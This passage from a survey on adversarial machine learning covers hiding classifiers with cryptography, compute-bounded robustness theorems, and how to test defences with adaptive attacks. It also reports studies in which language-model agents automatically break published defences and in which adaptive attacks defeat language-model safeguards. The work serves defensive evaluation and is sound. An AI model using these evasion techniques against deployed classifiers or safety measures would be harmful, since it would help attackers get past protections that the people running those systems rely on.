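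Video services and payment apps have a similar problem, because they need to run a cipher on a customer's device without revealing the cipher's key. Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot proposed the first solutions in 2003, for the standard ciphers DES and AES. They turned each cipher into a network of lookup tables and scrambled the tables so that no single table contained information about the key. In 2004 Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi broke the AES version by analysing tables together. Attackers soon broke later designs too, and in 2016 Bos and colleagues developed an automated way to break most of them.

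Researchers have since held four public contests in which designers submitted programs with hidden keys and anyone could attack them.

| Year | Algorithm | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | All broken, the strongest after 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 24 broken during the contest, 3 later |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | All broken within two days |
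| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | All broken, the strongest after almost five days |

These designers had an easier task than someone hiding a classifier. A cipher's key is short, and cryptographers design the cipher so that its outputs reveal nothing useful about the key. A classifier has millions of parameters, and its outputs have to be informative.

Hiding the key may not be enough even for a cipher, because an attacker can copy the whole program and use it to decrypt, which is known as code lifting. An evasion attacker can similarly run an obfuscated classifier without learning its weights.

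### Adversarial examples that are hard to find

Cryptography can also help defend a classifier without hiding it. Rusu and colleagues distinguish defences that make a classifier insensitive to perturbations from defences that make a successful perturbation computationally hard to find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved that the second approach can work for at least one artificial task, where adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

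The proof relies on digital signatures, which are created with a secret key and checked with a public key. Without the secret key, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message.

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier h that makes few errors on ordinary inputs but is vulnerable to small changes, measured by the number of bits changed. They create a new task from it:

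1. Take an ordinary input x with label y, and generate a fresh pair of keys for it.
2. Sign x with the secret key to get a short signature σ, then discard the secret key.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even if somebody changes many of its bits.
4. Combine x, σ and the encoded public key into one new input, and keep the label y.

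The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns h(x). Otherwise, it reports tampering.

An attacker receives one of these inputs and wins by changing it, within a budget, so that the classifier returns a wrong label without reporting tampering. The proof shows why an efficient attacker almost never gains anything:

1. Without an attack, every signature is valid, so the new classifier makes exactly as many errors as h.
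2. An attacker could replace the public key with one of their own and sign anything. But this requires changing more bits than the code can correct, which exceeds the budget.
3. The public key therefore stays the same, and a changed x needs a new signature that is valid under that key.
4. Anyone who could produce one could forge signatures. If the scheme is secure, the attacker's chance of doing so is negligible.

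An attacker with unlimited computing power can still succeed by changing x as before, then trying every possible signature until one is valid. Suppose evading h takes 10 changed bits, a signature has 200 bits, and the code corrects up to 1,000 changes. Then an adversarial example exists that differs from the original input in at most 210 bits, but an efficient attacker cannot find one even when allowed to change 1,000 bits.

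Garg and colleagues also give a version in which the classifier must always choose a label. It outputs 1 if the input contains a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Inputs of class 1 contain many copies of a signature, so an attacker would have to damage every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, and would have to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1.

### What the attacker sees, and why photographs are different

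In the formal game, the attacker can see the input and its label, query the classifier, and draw new examples of the task. Only the discarded signing key is secret. The classifier contains no secret because the public key comes with each input, so the proof would still hold if the attacker could read every parameter. The result therefore supports using cryptography against evasion, but not hiding the model.

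It also depends on someone other than the attacker having signed the input. A malware author creates the whole file, and could generate a new key pair and sign it. In the game, the budget prevents this by keeping the attacker close to an input that someone else made. In practice, a trusted authority would have to control the keys, but criminals have already obtained valid certificates for malware such as LockerGoga.

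Photographs do not normally come with signatures. A camera could add them, but then cropping or compressing a picture would count as tampering. Signatures also would not help against someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, because a camera working correctly would sign the photograph of the altered sign.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether a natural task such as image classification could have the same property without an added signature. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) had already ruled this out for tasks whose input features are statistically independent, when the attacker is limited in how many features it can change. They proved that an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples for such tasks by changing only a small share of the features.

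Garg and colleagues show that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse against a classifier than attackers with unlimited computing power, and a few technical conditions hold, then some problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) are hard even on average. Proving that a classifier has this kind of protection would therefore prove a statement stronger than P ≠ NP, which is itself unproven. Designers would instead have to assume that some problem is hard, as cryptographers do.

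### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask what happens when the attacker and the defender have different amounts of computing power. They measure each side's budget by the number of logic gates in its circuit. The attacker may submit any inputs, not only slightly altered ones, but the defender may flag inputs that look unusual. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

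- An adversarial defence. The defender publishes an accurate classifier with all its parameters. Attackers within their budget then either fail to cause many errors or submit inputs that the defender flags.
- A watermark. The classifier's owner has secret test inputs that look ordinary but that anyone using a copy gets wrong, unless they spend about as much computation as the owner did. The owner can use these errors to prove that the copy is stolen.
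- A transferable attack. The attacker can produce ordinary-looking inputs that every defender within the budget gets wrong, whatever classifier they train.

A watermark of this kind is a harmless use of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only its creator knows how to trigger. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* recounts that cryptographers have shown that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that users cannot detect. Published parameters can therefore hide a secret, but this one helps an attacker.

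As a rule of thumb, the theorem implies that building a defence against an attacker who can perform T operations takes about T² operations, if such a defence exists. If the attacker can perform a billion operations, the defender would need about a billion billion.

The s² term comes from game theory. A player in a zero-sum game can do almost as well as possible by choosing at random from a short list of strategies, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of options. There are roughly 2^(3s log s) circuits with s gates, so the list contains about s log s circuits. Since each has s gates, a circuit that contains the whole list needs about s² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

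Extra computing power doesn't guarantee a defence. Głuch and colleagues construct a task in which the defender loses despite a larger budget. The classifier must decide which side of a line a point lies on, and half of the points arrive encrypted. With a budget of about 1/ε, the attacker learns the line to within an error of ε, picks points very close to it, and encrypts them. The defender cannot see that these points are unusually difficult, and a budget of nearly 1/ε² is not enough to learn the line precisely enough to classify them. If ε is 0.01%, an attacker with a budget of about 10,000 can defeat a defender with a budget that grows towards 100 million, ignoring constant factors. (An encrypted answer can take several valid forms, so this task falls outside the main theorem.)

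The guarantees are also weak. In the formal theorem, the defence need only pass a batch of ordinary inputs 13 times in 24, and may miss a successful attack up to 11 times in 24. Flagging batches by coin toss would give 12 in 24 for both. The proof also gives no practical way to find the defence, since the game has an astronomical number of strategies.

### Newer theorems

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, removed the watermark from the list of possible outcomes. They prove that for any learnable classification task, a budget of about the square of the opponent's is enough for either an attack that fools every defender with the smaller budget or a defence that withstands every attacker with the smaller budget. The larger budget guarantees the defender a defence only in the second case.

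Hiding the parameters makes little difference in either case, because the transferable attack works without access to the model and the defence works even when the attacker has the model. The defender's only secret is a coin toss for each input, which decides whether to look for signs of an attack or to compare the published model's answer with that of a second set of classifiers. However, the theorem does not cover opponents with similar budgets, where secrecy might still matter.

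The theorem's guarantees remain far from practical. For one choice of settings, it guarantees either an attack that causes errors on at least 10% of inputs, or a defence that limits errors to 25% unless it flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones. That difference may be as small as 0.005 percentage points, which a defender could need hundreds of millions of inputs to detect.

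The same paper shows that tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, can behave differently. It constructs a task in which attackers can defeat any published model of limited size, but a defender who does additional computation after seeing each input can resist them. This is a reason to use additional computation at prediction time, although the task is artificial. The paper also cites Croce and colleagues (2022), who tested defences for image classifiers that adapt at prediction time and found that none improved on fixed ones.

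Some theoretical results are also encouraging for designers who keep no secrets. Głuch and colleagues prove that if the correct rule comes from a sufficiently simple class, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, learning to resist a known set of perturbations takes at most a constant factor more training examples than ordinary learning. The theorem does not limit computing time, so finding the robust classifier may still be impractical.

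### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data that it cannot read. Enc encrypts an input x, Eval runs a classifier f on the encrypted input, and Dec decrypts the result with a secret key. The scheme guarantees that

Dec( Eval( f, Enc(x) ) ) = f(x)

A hospital could send an encrypted scan to a company's server and decrypt the diagnosis it returns. This would hide the scan from the company and the classifier's weights from the hospital. A company could also encrypt its weights before running the classifier on a rented computer, so that the computer's owner could not read them.

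But the equation holds for adversarial examples too. If f misclassifies an altered image, encrypting the image and decrypting the result gives the same wrong answer. The keys in block shuffling and LINAC work differently, because the classifier trains on the transformed images and learns a different function. Here, decryption cancels the encryption exactly. (Some systems replace parts of a network with simpler formulas to speed up encrypted computation. This may change which inputs the network misclassifies, but it gives no reason to expect fewer of them.)

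An attacker who can send inputs and decrypt the answers can therefore use the usual query attacks. Encryption may even help the attacker, because encrypted versions of two nearly identical images look unrelated to the server. A detector such as Blacklight, which looks for series of similar queries, could no longer recognise these series.

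## Testing such defences and deciding when to use them

A robust accuracy of 60% can mean that 60% of the images have no adversarial example within the budget, or that some of them do but the attack missed it. A tester can find out which by changing the attack in ways that should have a known effect and checking whether that effect appears.

### Checking the attack before trusting the result

The easiest way to check an attack is to raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey. No classifier can tell those images apart, so even this simple attack leaves only about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If a supposedly stronger attack leaves 40% at that budget, it is broken, and its result at 8/255 is unreliable too.

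The tester then compares PGD with FGSM at the same budget. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it should lower accuracy more, as it did on Mądry and colleagues' network (45.8% against 56.1%). If FGSM's single step lowers accuracy more, the gradients at PGD's later steps are misleading. The tester should also keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling and, for a randomised defence, do the same with the number of draws that EOT averages.

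A white-box gradient attack should also succeed more often than attacks that have less information, such as Square Attack or a transfer attack. The fixed-average version of Iijima and colleagues' keyed ensemble failed this check, because Square Attack defeated it and the gradient attack, Auto-PGD, did not. A real attacker will use whatever works, so an image should count as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails.

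To check the gradient itself, the tester picks a direction v, moves the input a small distance η each way, and compares the measured slope of the loss with the calculated one:

v · ∇ₓJ ≈ ( J(x + ηv) − J(x − ηv) ) / 2η

The result of this check depends on the step size η. For example, the score of the one-pixel classifier with rounding has a calculated slope of 0 at a pixel value of 0.46. With η = 0.01, the score is −1 on both sides, so the measured slope is also 0 and the check passes. With η = 0.05, the score is −1 at 0.41 and +1 at 0.51, so the measured slope is 2/0.1 = 20. Small steps show whether the software calculated the gradient correctly, while steps about as large as the budget show whether the gradient indicates what an attacker can reach.

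Finally, the tester reveals the defender's secrets one at a time (the design, the weights, the key or random seed), adapts the attack after each, and reports accuracy at every stage. The toy spam filter catches 80% of attempts by an attacker who knows its dictionary and tries two changes at random, but none by an attacker who knows its weights. All 80 points therefore depend on keeping the weights secret, which a report giving only the 80% figure would not show.

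### AutoAttack and the thirteen defences

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, 2020) describes attacks that defeated thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, even though the designers had all tried to test their defences with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

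Croce and Hein released AutoAttack the same year to deal with a more mundane problem, which was that people ran standard attacks with badly chosen settings. It has no settings to tune and combines four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack. The comparison between gradient and gradient-free attacks is therefore built in. One of the losses is

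−( z_y − max z_k ) / ( z₁ − z₃ ), over all classes k other than y

where z_y is the raw score of the correct class and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100, roughly what defensive distillation does, leaves this ratio and its slope unchanged, so the gradient does not vanish. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported in all but one case.

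However, AutoAttack does not adapt to a new defence. It left the CIFAR-100 version of "Ensemble everything everywhere" with 47.9% accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues reduced to 13.6% with adaptive attacks built from known techniques. They think breaking a defence rarely takes new ideas any more, and that the problem is how designers test. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise blame lax evaluation for some of the slow progress on even simple robustness problems.

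Researchers have repeated the mistake in privacy, where model inversion attacks try to reconstruct people's faces from a network trained on them. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, only replaced the attack's loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. Against one defence that suppresses gradients, the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognised rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

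### Can a language model do the testing?

If adaptive attacks cannot be automated, every new defence needs an expert to attack it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can automate these attacks. They started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code, and got the code for 46 papers to run, yielding 51 defences. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must alter the images within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

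The most successful approach had the model work in four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the first version of the study, and the table shows the number of real defences, out of 51, for which it completed each step.

| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

Most of the failures came before any attack began, because research code is messy and often old. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of the TensorFlow library. Obfuscated gradients caused some of the later failures, in which the model followed a useless gradient and never found a fix.

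In the July 2025 version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the course ones. Their best combination of agents broke 37% and 87% respectively. These models are old, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do. A perfect score may also be impossible, because a defence counts as broken only if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, that threshold is 43.7%, so it would count as unbroken with its 45.8% accuracy under attack.

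Agents have since begun to devise attacks as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), they produced white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and the researchers want defences to be tested against at least this kind of automated search. Adaptive attackers defeated most of the twelve language-model defences examined in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

### DRIFT and its diagnostics

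*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) proposes a randomised defence and reports several of these checks. The defence puts four small filters in front of an existing image classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Training pushes the gradients through different filters towards right angles to each other, so that a perturbation made for one filter should have little effect on the others. The table shows results for a vision transformer on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

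| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.5% |
| PGD, attacker unaware of DRIFT | 74.7% |
| PGD with BPDA, 5 draws per step | 64.2% |
| PGD, 5 draws per step | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 draws per step | 44.4% |
| PGD, 20 draws per step | 38.6% |

Guesmi and Shafique emphasise the 64.2% accuracy under BPDA, but BPDA is meant for steps that have no usable gradient. DRIFT's filters have one, so the approximation only weakens the attack. Their main comparisons with other defences use five random draws, although their own test shows accuracy falling by another 19 points with twenty draws. Five draws include all four filters only 23% of the time. An attacker who knows the design can instead compute the gradient through each of the four filters once and get the exact average. Until somebody runs that attack, 38.6% is the best available upper limit on DRIFT's accuracy under attack.

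The finite-difference check is weak evidence that the calculated gradients are accurate, because the typical error is at least as large as the typical slope. The calculated and measured slopes typically differed by 0.005 to 0.008, which Guesmi and Shafique consider small. But the gradient's median length was 1.67, and a 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 values, so the slope in a random direction is typically only 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The calculated and measured slopes probably differ because Guesmi and Shafique calculated the gradient as if the filters were absent.

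They also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth surface, but each point on the plot averages 128 draws, far more than their attacks used, and both directions were random. Zhang and colleagues plotted one direction that led to an adversarial example, where any roughness is more likely to appear. In DRIFT's widest budget test, the attacker was unaware of the defence, and accuracy was still 58.6% at 20/255, which is a sign of a weak attack.

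DRIFT may still give some protection. If four gradients of equal length are at right angles, their average is half as long as each of them. An attacker who follows the average therefore gets about half the usual effect from each filter, but can make up for this by doubling the budget.

No independent test of DRIFT seems to have appeared by late 2026, though *DIGN* (2026) pursues the same idea with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the gradients for two noise draws had an average cosine of 0.02 in magnitude, compared with 0.43 for a network that used noise alone. If c is the average cosine between two gradients of equal length, the average of k draws has an alignment with the true average gradient of about

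√( c / ( c + (1 − c)/k ) )

Five draws give 0.89 when c = 0.43 but only 0.30 when c = 0.02, and in the second case a hundred draws give 0.82. A thorough test of this kind of defence needs more draws, so a tester who uses the customary number will overrate it.

### What OWASP and NIST advise

As of 2026, OWASP's guidance lists gradient masking among the ways to make a model robust, along with rounding, k-winners-take-all and added noise. OWASP warns that gradient masking may not work against every attack and that determined attackers can still get past such designs. It adds that hiding confidence scores can resemble gradient masking, which it calls "a fragile defense if used alone".

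The research supports these warnings better than it supports the list. OWASP suggests that combining gradient masking with ensembles may improve robustness, but He and colleagues found that a detector combining several squeezing methods was not much harder to fool than rounding alone. OWASP describes adversarial training as a form of gradient masking, but Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in it. OWASP also says that enough random transformations can make adversarial examples computationally difficult to create. BaRT, which uses such transformations, kept between 0% and 9.4% accuracy when Guesmi and Shafique ran AutoAttack with BPDA and EOT on four ImageNet networks. OWASP recommends measuring robustness with toolkits of standard attacks, which would miss any weakness that only an adaptive attack exposes.

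NIST's 2025 taxonomy follows the research more closely and names three kinds of defence that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no change within the attacker's budget alters the classifier's answer. None of them relies on secrecy. NIST also warns that many other defences looked good only because their designers tested them against weak attackers. The three defences are easiest to apply where a budget such as 8/255 describes the attacker well. For spam and malware, monotonic models and conserved features may work better.

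OWASP gives more useful advice about the system around the model. It recommends limiting the damage a wrong answer can do, which helps whether or not the attacker knows the model's parameters.

### How real attackers behave

The phishing study that NIST cites, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2023), describes phishers who never used gradients, so hiding gradients would not stop them. However, the study sampled only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. It would therefore have missed pages that the detector confidently misclassified, such as those produced by gradient attacks that aim well past the threshold.

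More recently, *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that skilled people still regularly succeed against language models by trial and error after automated attacks have failed. Gradient attacks are also getting cheaper and requiring less specialist skill every year, so defenders can rely less on attackers lacking expertise. In the first version of AutoAdvExBench, an automated attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

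### When concealment is worth its cost

Concealment helps most when an attacker gets few tries and is penalised for each failure. Suppose an example made on a surrogate succeeds 20% of the time, the highest rate for a surrogate in Suciu and colleagues' digit experiment. An attacker with ten independent tries then has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If a bank closes an account after one forged cheque, the attacker has only the 20% chance. Concealment protects a spam filter much less, because a spammer can send a million messages and profit from the 20% that get through. OWASP notes that some systems naturally limit attempts, as in medical imaging, where each scan takes time and staff.

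A secret can also be useful if it is replaced before an attacker can exploit it. In the 2024 white-box cryptography contest, the strongest program lasted almost five days before it was broken. If a provider replaced an equally strong obfuscation every week, it would be broken for about two days in seven. But the replacement has to change which inputs the classifier gets wrong. Obfuscating the same weights in a new way leaves every old adversarial example working, and even new keys may not help, as with MaungMaung and colleagues' LoRA classifiers.

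Replacement therefore has to be easy as well as effective. Changing a password takes almost no effort, but fully retraining a classifier for a new key, as MaungMaung and colleagues did, is hard to justify every week for every phone. Refreshing a server's model is easier because the provider has only one to replace and may be retraining it on new data anyway.

A rough calculation can show whether a defence that lowers clean accuracy is worth having. Let a be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, r the points of accuracy gained on those inputs, and c the points lost on all the others. If one successful attack does as much harm as h ordinary mistakes, the defence pays when

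h · a · r > (1 − a) · c

MaungMaung and colleagues' design with five keys and hidden layers lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points and kept 64.7% accuracy under their strongest transfer attack. If the undefended network would get every attacked image wrong, an assumption that favours the defence, r is 64.7. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm only when attackers alter at least 12% of the inputs. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, 0.13% is enough. The value of r must be measured with an adaptive attack, and it applies only while the secret is kept.

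Keeping the weights hidden on a server does not reduce clean accuracy, so it easily passes this test if the service would have run there anyway. But the owner may then neglect to make the model robust. It is safer to choose the model by its accuracy under attack when everything is revealed to the attacker, then add concealment without relying on it. If the weights leak, accuracy under attack falls to a level the owner has already measured and accepted.

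Secrecy also makes outside testing harder, because independent researchers can't run white-box attacks on a classifier whose details are hidden. A company can get round this by giving a few researchers the weights, keys and source code under contract, and paying them for every adversarial example they find.
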